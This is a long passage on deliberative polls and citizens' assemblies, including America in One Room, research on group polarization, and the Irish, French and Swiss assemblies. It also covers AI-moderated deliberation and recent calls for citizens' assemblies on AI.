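Of these schemes, only the dividend would do much for the young people whom employers have stopped hiring. Someone who never got a first office job has no previous wage or layoff on which to base a claim. The best American payroll data suggest that AI has so far affected employment by reducing the hiring of young people, so a programme built around layoffs could miss most of the early losses even if Congress funded it in full.

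## What happens when randomly chosen citizens discuss divisive issues

Voters would still have to accept even the best plan for paying the region's call-centre workers, and they disagree about taxes, immigration and trade. For about thirty years, political scientists have tested whether ordinary people handle such disagreements better in a different setting.

### From the invitation to the private vote

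A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after a briefing and moderated discussion. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988. Suppose the region holds such a poll about its call centres.

A polling firm draws residents at random, asks them what they think of wage insurance, a two-year delay and a limit on foreign workers, and invites them to spend a weekend discussing these options. It pays them and covers their travel. Ordinary public meetings tend to attract people with strong views and a free evening, a bias that random selection should remove. Participants also have more reason to think about the details than a voter among a million, who has almost no influence, because one person in a group of 13 can change the conversation.

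Some groups are more likely than others to accept invitations, so organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, education and home district. Quotas can't correct for traits that organisers don't measure. Suppose half the region trusts the government, and 8 per cent of the trusting half accept an invitation but only 2 per cent of the distrustful half. Then 80 per cent of the volunteers trust the government, even if they match the region's ages and sexes. Organisers can reduce the problem by also setting a quota for opinions on the subject under discussion.

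Participants then receive a briefing that advisers from opposing sides have checked, with arguments for and against each option. It gives people who follow different news sources a common set of facts. The briefing doesn't name the party behind each proposal, so readers can't simply side with their own party.

Organisers assign participants at random to small groups, which brings together people who would rarely choose each other's company, such as a call-centre worker and a business owner's accountant. A moderator makes sure the group covers both sides and draws out quiet members, without giving an opinion. This should prevent confident speakers from taking over. Each group then agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. This gives political opponents a shared task, and the mix of experts makes it harder for a single specialist to settle the matter.

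At the end, participants answer the opening questions again on a confidential form rather than by a show of hands. A resident who wants fewer foreign workers, or who thinks the region owes displaced workers nothing, can say so without the neighbours finding out.

A citizens' assembly is also a group of residents chosen by lot, and it uses most of the same steps as a deliberative poll. It usually meets over several weekends, and its members must draft and vote on recommendations. British Columbia's had about 160 members. Members can add an option that the organisers left out, which gives the organisers less control over the agenda. But people who must agree on a text also feel more pressure to go along with the group. A deliberative poll avoids that by asking only what each person thinks.

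### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll, America in One Room, took place in a Dallas hotel over a long weekend in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the event. The survey organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters from a national panel, and all but three finished the weekend. NORC also surveyed a control group of 844 people at about the same times as the participants. The control group received no briefing and joined no discussion, so a change in the national mood would have shown up in their answers too.

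The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 all weekend, alternating 90-minute discussions with 90-minute question sessions with experts. Groups could also send factual questions to neutral fact checkers. Everyone rated 47 proposals before and after the event, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

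Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that had divided the parties most. To be included, a proposal had to be rated 0 by at least 15 per cent of one party and 10 by at least 15 per cent of the other. In each party, most members with an opinion also had to be on the same side of the scale as those who gave the extreme rating. The table gives the average ratings for ten of the 26.

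| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Give more visas to low-skilled workers in industries that need them | 7.3 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Keep protecting people brought illegally as children (DACA) | 8.7 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
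| Send aid to reduce poverty and violence in Central America | 7.5 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Tax the wealth of the richest every year | 8.2 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Cut the corporate tax rate from 21 to 15 per cent | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond ("baby bonds") | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

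On immigration, most of the change came from Republicans. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave before applying to come back fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and the share who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Republicans also went from opposing to supporting extra visas for low-skilled workers, a question close to that of who should staff the region's care homes. Democrats moved further away from where Republicans had started on four of the five immigration proposals, but the parties ended up closer together because Republicans moved much more.

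A supporter of tighter limits could fairly ask whether the organisers had biased the weekend's discussions. Advisers with opposing views had vetted the briefing, and more than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them. Bias could still have come from the choice of experts or from what participants told each other. Many had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about those people's experiences. In a group of 13, a story about a cousin probably carries more weight than a figure about wages, and a small cost to each of many workers doesn't produce such stories.

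The economic results are a better defence of the organisers, because a weekend tilted to the left should not have made Democrats less supportive of baby bonds and a $15 minimum wage. Democrats' support for baby bonds, an idea from a Democratic presidential candidate, fell from 62 to 21 per cent, and their support for the $15 minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 per cent. They worried about the national debt and about imposing one wage on places with different living costs.

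None of these ten proposals was about AI, but several resemble the region's choices. In Dallas, discussion weakened support for restricting immigration and for some expensive benefits, while support for a trade agreement rose in both parties. The parties remained far apart on taxing the richest. If the region's residents reacted the same way, they might agree to admit care workers but still disagree about who should pay the people who lost their jobs.

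The parties ended up closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the movement was significant compared with the control group. On 21, only one party moved towards the other. The gap occasionally widened, as on the Green New Deal, where it grew from 4.6 to 5.0 points. People who started at 0 or 10 moved inwards on every proposal. Chance alone would produce some of this, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but the movement was larger than in the control group each time.

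Participants also warmed towards the other party, which they rated on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. Those with the most extreme opinions warmed most. The ten Republicans who had given extreme answers on at least 16 of the 26 proposals raised their average rating of Democrats from 5 to 29, though ten people is a very small sample. Even after these increases, ratings of the other party were still cold, far below the 66 to 74 or so that participants gave their own.

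Fishkin and colleagues explain the warming with the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. It holds that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice best when they meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate and have institutional support. Comment sections on news sites offer none of these conditions. Information alone seems to do much less. In earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the briefing changed their opinions little or not at all, and fact sheets about automation likewise failed to change views on immigration.

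### When everyone in the room agrees

These results conflict with considerable research on groups. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) argued that after discussing an issue, members of a group usually take a more extreme position in the direction they already leaned. This "group polarization" can happen inside a single party, church or trade union.

Sunstein traced the idea to experiments by J. A. F. Stoner, who asked management students about choices such as leaving a secure job for a new company with uncertain prospects. After discussing the choices in groups, 39 per cent of the students privately favoured more risk than before, 16 per cent favoured more caution and the rest did not change. On other questions, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain, later groups became more cautious. In both cases, groups moved further in the direction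 they already leaned.

One mechanism is a lopsided supply of arguments. Imagine four call-centre workers who mildly favour a two-year limit on foreign workers. Each knows two arguments for it and the same one against, that care homes need staff. If their arguments in favour are all different, each worker can leave the discussion knowing eight arguments for the limit and still only one against, although nobody has lied or applied pressure. If four care-home managers with the opposite mix of arguments join the discussion, everyone hears roughly eight arguments on each side.

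The other mechanism is social comparison. People like to see themselves as a little bolder, tougher or more generous than average, in whichever of these ways their group admires. A worker who thinks of herself as tough on immigration may find that the others are just as tough, and then take a harder line to stay tougher than average. In experiments on risk, learning other people's positions without hearing their reasons produced about half as large a shift as a full discussion.

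Sunstein found signs of this among federal judges in Washington, DC. He looked at three-judge panels on which most judges were likely to be hostile to a government agency on political grounds. These panels upheld the agency's reading of the law 62 per cent of the time when they included appointees of both parties, but 33 per cent of the time when all three judges were appointees of one party. Sunstein acknowledged that the comparison is only suggestive.

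Sunstein saw that the groups in Fishkin's early polls did not polarize systematically. He credited the balanced materials and noted that groups drawn equally from two opposing camps tend to move towards the middle. But he thought much of Fishkin's data fitted his own law of group polarization. In one poll, the share who wanted more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support rose from 70 to 85 per cent.

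Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, later tested this with 21 deliberative polls from Britain, the United States, China, Bulgaria, Australia and the European Union. For each issue discussed by each of 372 small groups, they checked whether the group's average opinion had moved towards the nearer extreme. It had done so in 45 per cent of the 2,601 cases. If Sunstein's law governed these discussions, the share would be well above half. Groups also did not generally move towards the opinions of their male, richer or better-educated members.

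Luskin and colleagues suspect that discussions that must end in consensus or a public vote would do worse, because people would have more reason to go along with an emerging majority. This concern applies to citizens' assemblies. Fishkin is also a co-author of this paper, so the evidence from people who don't run deliberative polls is particularly useful.

### The Finnish experiments

In 2012 Finnish political scientists tested whether the rules of deliberation could prevent group polarization on immigration. They sent 14 questions to 12,000 randomly chosen adults around the city of Turku and scored the answers from 0 (most opposed to immigration) to 14 (most favourable). They left out people near the middle, sorted the rest into opponents and supporters, and randomly assigned volunteers to like-minded groups or to mixed groups of four opponents and four supporters.

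All the groups received the same short briefing and the same rules: respect other people's opinions, give reasons and stay open to opposing views. They then talked for about four hours with a trained moderator. The researchers expected the like-minded groups to become more extreme, but the groups of opponents did not.

| Participants | Change in score by the end of the day |
|---|---|
| Opponents in mixed groups | +1.8 |
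| Opponents in like-minded groups | +0.7 |
| Opponents in the control group | +0.5 |
| Supporters in mixed groups | No significant change |
| Supporters in like-minded groups | Slightly more favourable |
| Supporters in the control group | −0.5 |

The control group, which only filled in questionnaires, drifted towards the middle, perhaps because people who give extreme answers the first time tend to give less extreme ones the second time. Compared with the control group, opponents who talked among themselves shifted by only about 0.2, so the safest reading is that they did not radicalise. Opponents in mixed groups shifted by about 1.3 more than the control group. Of these 44 opponents, 14 crossed to the favourable side, while no supporter crossed the other way.

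Part of Sunstein's prediction held, because the like-minded supporters became slightly more favourable while similar people in the control group became less so. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found no difference in social background, thinking or feelings between people who became more extreme and people who became more moderate. They also dispute the usual assumption that moderation is the good outcome. Sunstein similarly conceded that group polarization probably strengthened the movement against slavery.

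Few of the people drawn by lottery for the experiment ended up taking part. Of the 12,000 adults, 4,681 answered the first survey. Of those invited to take part, 805 said yes; the researchers selected 366 people, and 207 of them turned up. Among the selected opponents of immigration, those who stayed away were more hostile to it than those who came. The briefing left out statistics on crime and unemployment because they were controversial, though an opponent might have thought them the most relevant.

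An experiment in which every group follows the rules also can't show that the rules made the difference. A later Finnish study addressed this by giving only some groups a facilitator and rules. It sorted 187 Finnish speakers into like-minded groups by their attitude towards the country's Swedish-speaking minority and had them discuss the status of the Swedish language. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports that free discussion led to group polarization and that groups with deliberative norms avoided it. Sunstein and Fishkin therefore both seem to be right about the settings they studied. Without rules, people who agree make each other more extreme, and fairly modest rules can prevent it.

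### Northern Ireland and Belgium

American partisans dislike each other but mostly accept the same constitution. In Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics disagree about which country they should belong to, and most of their children attend separate schools. In 2007, parents in Omagh, where a bomb had killed 29 people nine years earlier, took part in a deliberative poll on the future of local schooling. Fishkin and colleagues report that Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason afterwards.

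The organisers avoided the most dangerous question, whether Northern Ireland should join the Irish Republic, and had the parents discuss a related practical one, as Stephen Holmes recommended in his defence of gag rules. The region could similarly ask residents how to staff its care homes before asking them how many immigrants it should admit.

In Belgium, the political scientists Didier Caluwaerts and Kris Deschouwer brought together Dutch and French speakers, whose political parties and news media are largely separate. They varied whether groups contained one language community or both, and the rule for reaching a decision. The mixed groups discussed more respectfully and gave better reasons. Discussion was poorest in single-language groups that could decide by simple majority. This last result complicates the warning about consensus, because a group that needs broad agreement has to win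 over its minority instead of outvoting it.

In these examples, both groups were in the room. But the Dallas event included no undocumented immigrants, because NORC recruited only registered voters, so the people most affected by the immigration proposals depended on others to describe their lives. The region could instead draw names from all its residents, including some of the 1,000 newcomers who can't vote. Their presence might make it harder to argue bluntly for limits, but the final questionnaire would still be private.

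### What remains a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*) followed up with the Dallas participants in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. They averaged each person's ratings of the 26 divisive proposals into a score from liberal to conservative. The scores had moved most of the way back to their starting points, and a comparison with the control group found no lasting effect. A smaller reversal followed a later event in the series, after which Republican support for letting citizens register to vote online rose from 30 to 48 per cent, then fell to 38 per cent within three months.

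In October 2020 the Dallas participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Compared with the control group, participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about who controlled Congress and were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing.

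That explanation accounts for only a small part of the difference. A lead 24 points larger means that about 12 more voters in every 100 chose Biden instead of Trump. The researchers estimate that the opinion changes of that weekend raised the chance of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, or 6 among people slightly left of centre. Greater interest in the campaign made people more likely to vote, but it had no significant effect on their intention to vote for Biden. The differences between participants and the control group stayed stable over the year, but the researchers do not show that there were none at the start, so part of the gap may come from who agreed to go to Dallas.

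Researchers are now looking for such effects in other elections. Fishkin, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, uses a larger experiment and a one-year follow-up at the American midterm elections to ask whether deliberation makes people more deliberative voters. Siu, in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, uses two later surveys to follow more than 400 young people who met in July 2024.

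Fishkin and colleagues think a deliberative poll is still useful as advice even if participants' opinions later fade, because a government that consults the public should want to know what people think when they have just heard the arguments. Courts don't reopen a trial because the jurors have forgotten the evidence a year later. Their argument is good if the purpose is to advise a council that will decide soon, but weak if the hope is to make society less divided, because participants go home to the same friends, news and campaigns.

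### The people who stayed at home

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that randomly chosen citizens are a fair sample of the public only until they start to deliberate. Afterwards they hold opinions that the public does not share, because the public hasn't heard the same arguments. If a government simply adopts their recommendations, it asks all other citizens to obey decisions that they had no part in and may still reject.

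After the Dallas weekend, 40 per cent of Republican participants still wanted undocumented immigrants to leave before applying to return, about half as many as before. A Republican who reads this at home can't know whether he would have changed his mind or stayed with the 40 per cent, and he has no obvious reason to defer to either group.

Defenders of citizens' assemblies can answer that voters already defer to somebody, often their party's leaders. A hundred residents who spent several weekends on wage insurance, with no donors and no election to win, may be a better guide than a party leader. But voters can remove a party leader, and they have no similar way to hold assembly members accountable after the assembly ends.

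Lafont would keep these forums and use them to start a public argument. If an assembly's conclusions differ sharply from ordinary opinion polls, other citizens learn that there are arguments they have not considered, and they can demand that politicians respond. The region's council could publish the assembly's vote and reasons, then wait some months before deciding. The drawback is that party leaders and lobbyists would also use those months to argue their case.

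Fishkin's own answer is to let many more people deliberate. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday before a presidential election on which the whole country would discuss the issues in small groups. The practical obstacle is finding enough moderators, since the region's million residents would need 100,000 of them to meet in groups of ten on one day.

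### Software as moderator

Stanford researchers have built a platform that uses software instead of a human to moderate small video discussions. According to Fishkin and colleagues, it has handled up to 1,000 people in 104 groups, and organisers have used it in Japan, Hong Kong, Chile, Canada and the United States. This makes large deliberations much cheaper because participants don't need hotel rooms.

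AI can also do the harder job of writing a statement that a divided group will accept. In October 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* that tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the group. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks a winner by treating these predictions as votes. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

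More than 5,000 participants in Britain preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Their opinions also moved closer together. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms while keeping to the majority's position. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members matched the British population.

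A preference of 56 per cent is only slightly more than half, and the human mediators were other participants without professional training. Members wrote to the system instead of talking to one another, so they missed the personal contact that probably warmed feelings in Dallas. Agreement on wording can be shallow, as may happen when pollsters ask about protecting workers without saying who would pay.

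Newer research has tested AI on American partisans, though in one-to-one conversations rather than groups. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and whether it agreed with the participant.

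The most effective partner was a chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party, it reduced affective polarization by 5.3 points (about 11 per cent) and the distance people saw between the parties on the issue by 9.6 points (about 19 per cent). This fits the climate research, in which people overestimated how much the other side opposed policies they liked. A disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party also lowered affective polarization by 3.1 points, mostly because people felt cooler towards their own side.

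Participants' opinions on the issue itself did not change. Almost all the effects had disappeared by the follow-up survey at least four weeks later. People also found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, so they may not seek them out.

Neither study directly tested the region's problem. The Habermas Machine helped groups agree on a statement, but their members did not have to sort themselves by party. Kim and colleagues worked with committed partisans, who did not have to agree on anything with another person. A fair test for the region would ask mixed groups of call-centre workers, owners and recent immigrants to divide the 60 million a year, and compare a human mediator with a machine.

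## What citizens' assemblies led to, from Ireland and France to AI

Assemblies can usually only advise, so even if a mixed group of residents agreed on how to divide the region's 60 million, the council could ignore them. Just after Ireland's assembly on drug use finished, the Irish politician Ó Cathasaigh asked the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, how to keep such reports from being "idly left on a shelf" (*Citizens' Assembly on Education*). The Taoiseach replied that governments had carried out many of the recommendations, but that no government has to accept them.

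### Ireland and abortion

In 1983 two-thirds of Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. The large parties were divided internally on abortion and avoided reopening the question. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that abortion was lawful when the mother's life was at risk, but parliament did not pass a law saying so until 2013. It acted after the death of Savita Halappanavar, whom a Galway hospital had refused an abortion while she was miscarrying.

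After the 2016 election, a new government handed the subject to 99 citizens chosen by lot and chaired by a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy. Critics thought ministers were buying time, and the critics may have been right. But there was a precedent in an earlier convention of politicians and citizens, which had recommended same-sex marriage. In 2015, 62 per cent of voters approved it.

Irish assemblies have a firmer legal footing than most. Both houses of parliament set them up by resolution, and they operate independently of the government, as the Taoiseach explained in a written answer (Dáil Éireann, 2025). The 2016 resolution sent the assembly's report to a parliamentary committee. It also committed the government to answer every recommendation and, if it accepted one that needed a referendum, to say when the vote would take place.

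Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017, hearing from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision. In the secret ballot that followed, 87 per cent of members said the constitution should not keep the Eighth Amendment as it stood, and 64 per cent said abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reason, most of them favouring a time limit of 12 or 22 weeks.

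Many politicians called this far too liberal for the country. The parliamentary committee heard its own witnesses and in December 2017 recommended removing the amendment and allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks. Micheál Martin, then leader of the opposition, announced a month later that the evidence had changed his mind. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent voted to remove the amendment, and by the end of the year parliament had passed a law with the 12-week limit.

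The assembly predicted which side would win the referendum, but it is hard to conclude more than that. People often cite the closeness of the assembly's 64 per cent and the referendum's 66 per cent as proof that the assembly spoke for the country, but the two votes were on different questions. The referendum was on whether to replace the amendment with a power for parliament to legislate. The closest ballot in the assembly was the one in which 87 per cent rejected the existing text, and on that comparison the members were some 20 points more liberal than the public. However, voters knew that the government planned to allow abortion on request, which 64 per cent of members had supported, so that figure is a fair comparison too.

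The Irish assembly probably persuaded few voters directly. In the national broadcaster's exit poll, about two-thirds of voters had heard of it, and most of those knew that its members were ordinary citizens, but about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. Polls had also shown majorities for at least some liberalisation well before the assembly met. More plausibly, the assembly changed what politicians were willing to say. A party leader who feared his own members could now point to 99 citizens who had looked at the evidence and reached a clear conclusion. If so, the assembly helped to weaken a taboo among politicians that had already weakened among voters.

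The same assembly then discussed climate change, and this time some of its recommendations would cost people money. Among members, 80 per cent said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, and 89 per cent wanted a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming. The government later raised the carbon tax in steps, but it has never taxed farm emissions. Farmers are well organised and would bear the cost, and nobody planned a referendum that would have forced a decision.

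### The family and care referendums

In March 2024 the Irish voted on two amendments that also began in an assembly. A new group of 99 citizens had met in 2020 and 2021 to consider gender equality and made 45 recommendations. One was to replace a constitutional passage about a woman's "life within the home" with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care, at home and in the wider community. Another was to extend the constitution's protection of the family to families not based on marriage.

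The government wrote its own wording, and its care amendment said that the state would "strive" to support care given by family members. This was a weaker promise than the assembly had asked for, and it left out care in the community. Disability campaigners objected that it let the state avoid responsibility and left the work to relatives. The family amendment referred to "durable relationships", and ministers struggled to say which relationships would count. Most of the large parties, in government and opposition, supported both changes. Turnout was 44 per cent, and 67.7 per cent of voters rejected the family amendment while 73.9 per cent rejected the care amendment.

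The assembly may have drifted away from the public, as Cristina Lafont's argument about deliberating citizens would predict, or voters may have rejected the government's text rather than the assembly's. The result doesn't show which is true, because the assembly's wording was never on the ballot. Either way, the assembly did little to protect the proposals. A politician who changes what citizens recommended can hardly tell voters that the proposal came from people like them.

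Other Irish assemblies have waited a long time for government responses. According to a written reply published by Dáil Éireann (2024), three of the four assemblies the government had promised had been completed by May 2024. Departments were still drafting detailed responses to two of them, on Dublin's local government and on biodiversity, which had both finished more than a year earlier. The fourth, on education, had yet to meet.

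### France's climate convention

In November 2018 a planned rise in fuel tax set off the yellow vest protests, in which people who depended on their cars blocked roads across France. They objected largely to how the burden was shared, since rural commuters would pay more when the government had just cut taxes on wealth. The government dropped the increase. President Emmanuel Macron held a national debate and then called a Citizens' Convention on Climate.

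The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, chosen by lot, met from October 2019 to June 2020. They were asked to work out how France could cut its emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to send their proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations.

They produced 149 proposals, on subjects from home insulation to advertising. They did not propose a carbon tax, although the dispute over one was the reason they had been convened, and they hardly touched nuclear power. They also voted about two to one against one draft proposal, which would have cut the working week from 35 hours to 28 without loss of pay. In France, as in parliaments elsewhere, shorter hours proved harder to support than investment or regulation.

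Macron rejected three proposals within days of receiving them: a speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour on motorways, a change to the preamble of the constitution, and a 4 per cent levy on dividends for companies paying out more than 10 million euros a year. Polls suggested that most of the public also opposed the speed limit, which gave him some democratic justification for rejecting it. The levy was the members' main plan for making the better-off pay for the transition, and he said it would discourage investment.

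Most of the rest went into a climate law that parliament passed in August 2021, often in weaker form. The government claimed that it had adopted or begun about 100 of the proposals, in whole or in part, while the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that it had taken up only about a tenth unchanged. Both counts can be defended. The ban on short domestic flights, for example, became law but covers a small fraction of what the members asked for. They wanted to end flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, and the ban ended up covering three routes.

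The convention had also wanted to delay the 5G mobile network until someone had assessed its effects on health and the climate, but the government auctioned the frequencies in autumn 2020. Macron mocked opponents, suggesting they wanted to live like the Amish. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping that an assembly might slow down AI, since the state stood to make money from the auction and competitors abroad were already building 5G networks.

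Macron's promised referendum on writing environmental protection into the constitution never took place. The two chambers of parliament had to approve the same text first, and they could not agree on whether France should "guarantee" that protection.

The members met one last time in February 2021 to grade the government's response. On average, they gave it 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their work into account, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring the emissions target closer. Yet they gave 7.7 to the use of citizens' conventions in general. They seem to have felt let down mainly by Macron's promise that there would be no filter. By December 2020 he was saying that a text by 150 citizens was not the Bible or the Koran. That is a reasonable view of an assembly's role, but he should have stated it at the start.

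### Assemblies on AI

Several groups of citizens have now discussed AI, and so far little has happened as a result.

Belgium organised one of the first national panels while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends between February and April 2024 to say how Europe should deal with AI. The presidency set the question, and the panel's messages were advisory. Negotiators had already agreed on the text of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could comment on future priorities but not on the main law.

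The best-documented case is from French-speaking Switzerland, where the AI centre of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 answers to a questionnaire. Of those who answered, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and politics.

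The members chose the issues within the subject the organisers had set. By the end of the first weekend they had eight groups of issues, which they cut to five on the third day. One of the five was the world of work, which is somewhat surprising given the questionnaire results. Although 59 per cent had said they were very worried about job losses, preventing unemployment and supporting workers received only 9 per cent of the choices when respondents picked up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Privacy received 36 per cent. Work may have made the list because the members talked it through, or because they could choose five issues while respondents could pick only two priorities.

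On work, the members asked politicians to tax or levy providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and to adapt unemployment insurance. They asked employers' associations and unions to set aside part of their funds for retraining. Members of parliament almost never mention compensation, but it came up within four days once citizens could set the agenda. The proposal is one line long and gives no rate. It also does not say how to establish that AI caused a loss, a step at which American trade assistance often failed.

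Immigration does not appear in any of the proposals. This could be an encouraging sign that people can discuss AI and jobs without it. It could also mean that the discussion stopped before it became difficult, since nobody had to decide who would get the remaining jobs. The members were mostly Swiss nationals, very few were unemployed, and most described their finances as stable.

The members rated the organisers' neutrality highly, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. However, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory lecture and took part in the later hearings, and the members went on to recommend lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL among the recipients. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but a panel on AI should probably not have an AI research centre as its host, funder and main lecturer.

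The organisers credit the assembly with 20 proposals, although the English version of their report lists 19. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents the result as a "compass" for policymakers, but no authority had agreed in advance to reply. Switzerland is one of the few countries where anyone who collects 100,000 signatures in 18 months can force a national vote on a constitutional change. A levy on AI providers could reach the ballot that way if an organisation took it up.

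In the United States, 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, spent three weekends discussing how their county government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement by New America, a think tank that helped to present the results in November 2026. The county chose the question. The members discussed bias, accuracy, the environmental impact of data centres and better public services, and New America does not list jobs, taxes or immigration among the topics. The assembly has a practical advantage over the Swiss one because a county can rewrite the rules for its own offices without asking anyone else. Two members of the county council, one from each party, joined the public discussion of the results.

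The Brussels regional government chose responsible and sustainable digital technology as the theme of the region's fourth climate assembly, for which about 65 residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). The government will receive the assembly's recommendations. The brief includes fairness, but the emphasis is on energy, raw materials and access to services.

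The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* summarises a report whose recommendations came from 99 people at a one-day event. They came from central and local government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The designer called the event a "stakeholder assembly", and it was not a citizens' assembly because the participants were not chosen by lot to mirror the population. Their advice that Britain should set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI may well be good, but it is the view of interested and mostly professional people. They also suggested that new commercial data centres in Scotland should pay into a community trust, which resembles what the call-centre region's council could demand from a developer.

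### Ireland considers an AI assembly

Ireland seems the most likely country to hold a full national assembly on AI. Its parliament's committee on AI called for one in December 2025, as one of 85 recommendations, RTÉ reported. According to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, the purpose would be "inclusive public dialogue and democratic input on AI policy and ethics".

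The request had support across the parties. Dáil Éireann's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) for 26 February record that Sinéad Gibney, an opposition member, found the AI committee the most divisive of the three she sat on. She said the government side stressed competitiveness while the opposition stressed risk, and she was pleasantly surprised that they had agreed on a report. Darren O'Rourke, also from the opposition, wanted the discussion brought "into every living room in Ireland". Niamh Smyth, the minister responsible for AI, called an open civic discussion "a really good idea" but made no commitment.

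On 9 June 2026 the committee repeated the call in a second report. The committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argued that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action" and cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect up to 40 per cent of Irish jobs.

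A week later the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, whose change of mind had helped bring about the abortion referendum, answered questions about the government's AI strategy. According to Dáil Éireann's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) for 16 June, he acknowledged that AI would disrupt the labour market and said he had proposed a forum in which the government, unions and employers would examine its effects on the workplace. He did not mention a citizens' assembly.

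The government has since moved ahead without an assembly. Martin planned to chair a new cabinet committee on AI (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee*, 2026). The next day he announced the workplace forum and urged critics to concentrate on the positives (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). In November Geoghegan was still asking for an assembly, this time on technology's trade-offs, while his party was considering a temporary tax credit for firms that train their workers in AI (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026).

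### Why some assemblies changed the law

| Assembly | Promise made beforehand | Question | Public vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, abortion | Government answers each recommendation | One article of the constitution | Yes | Approved, and law changed |
| Ireland, gender equality | Government answers each recommendation | Broad, 45 recommendations | Yes, on the government's wording | Rejected |
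| France, climate | Proposals go forward "without a filter" | Broad, 149 proposals | Proposed, never held | Partly adopted, often weakened |
| French-speaking Switzerland, AI | None | Chosen by the members | No | A published report |

A prior commitment seems to matter, but a bigger promise isn't necessarily better. The Irish parliament promised only to refer the report and obtain an answer, which it could do whatever the citizens said. Macron promised to pass on measures he had not yet seen. Keeping that promise would have required him to accept a tax he opposed and win over a Senate he did not control.

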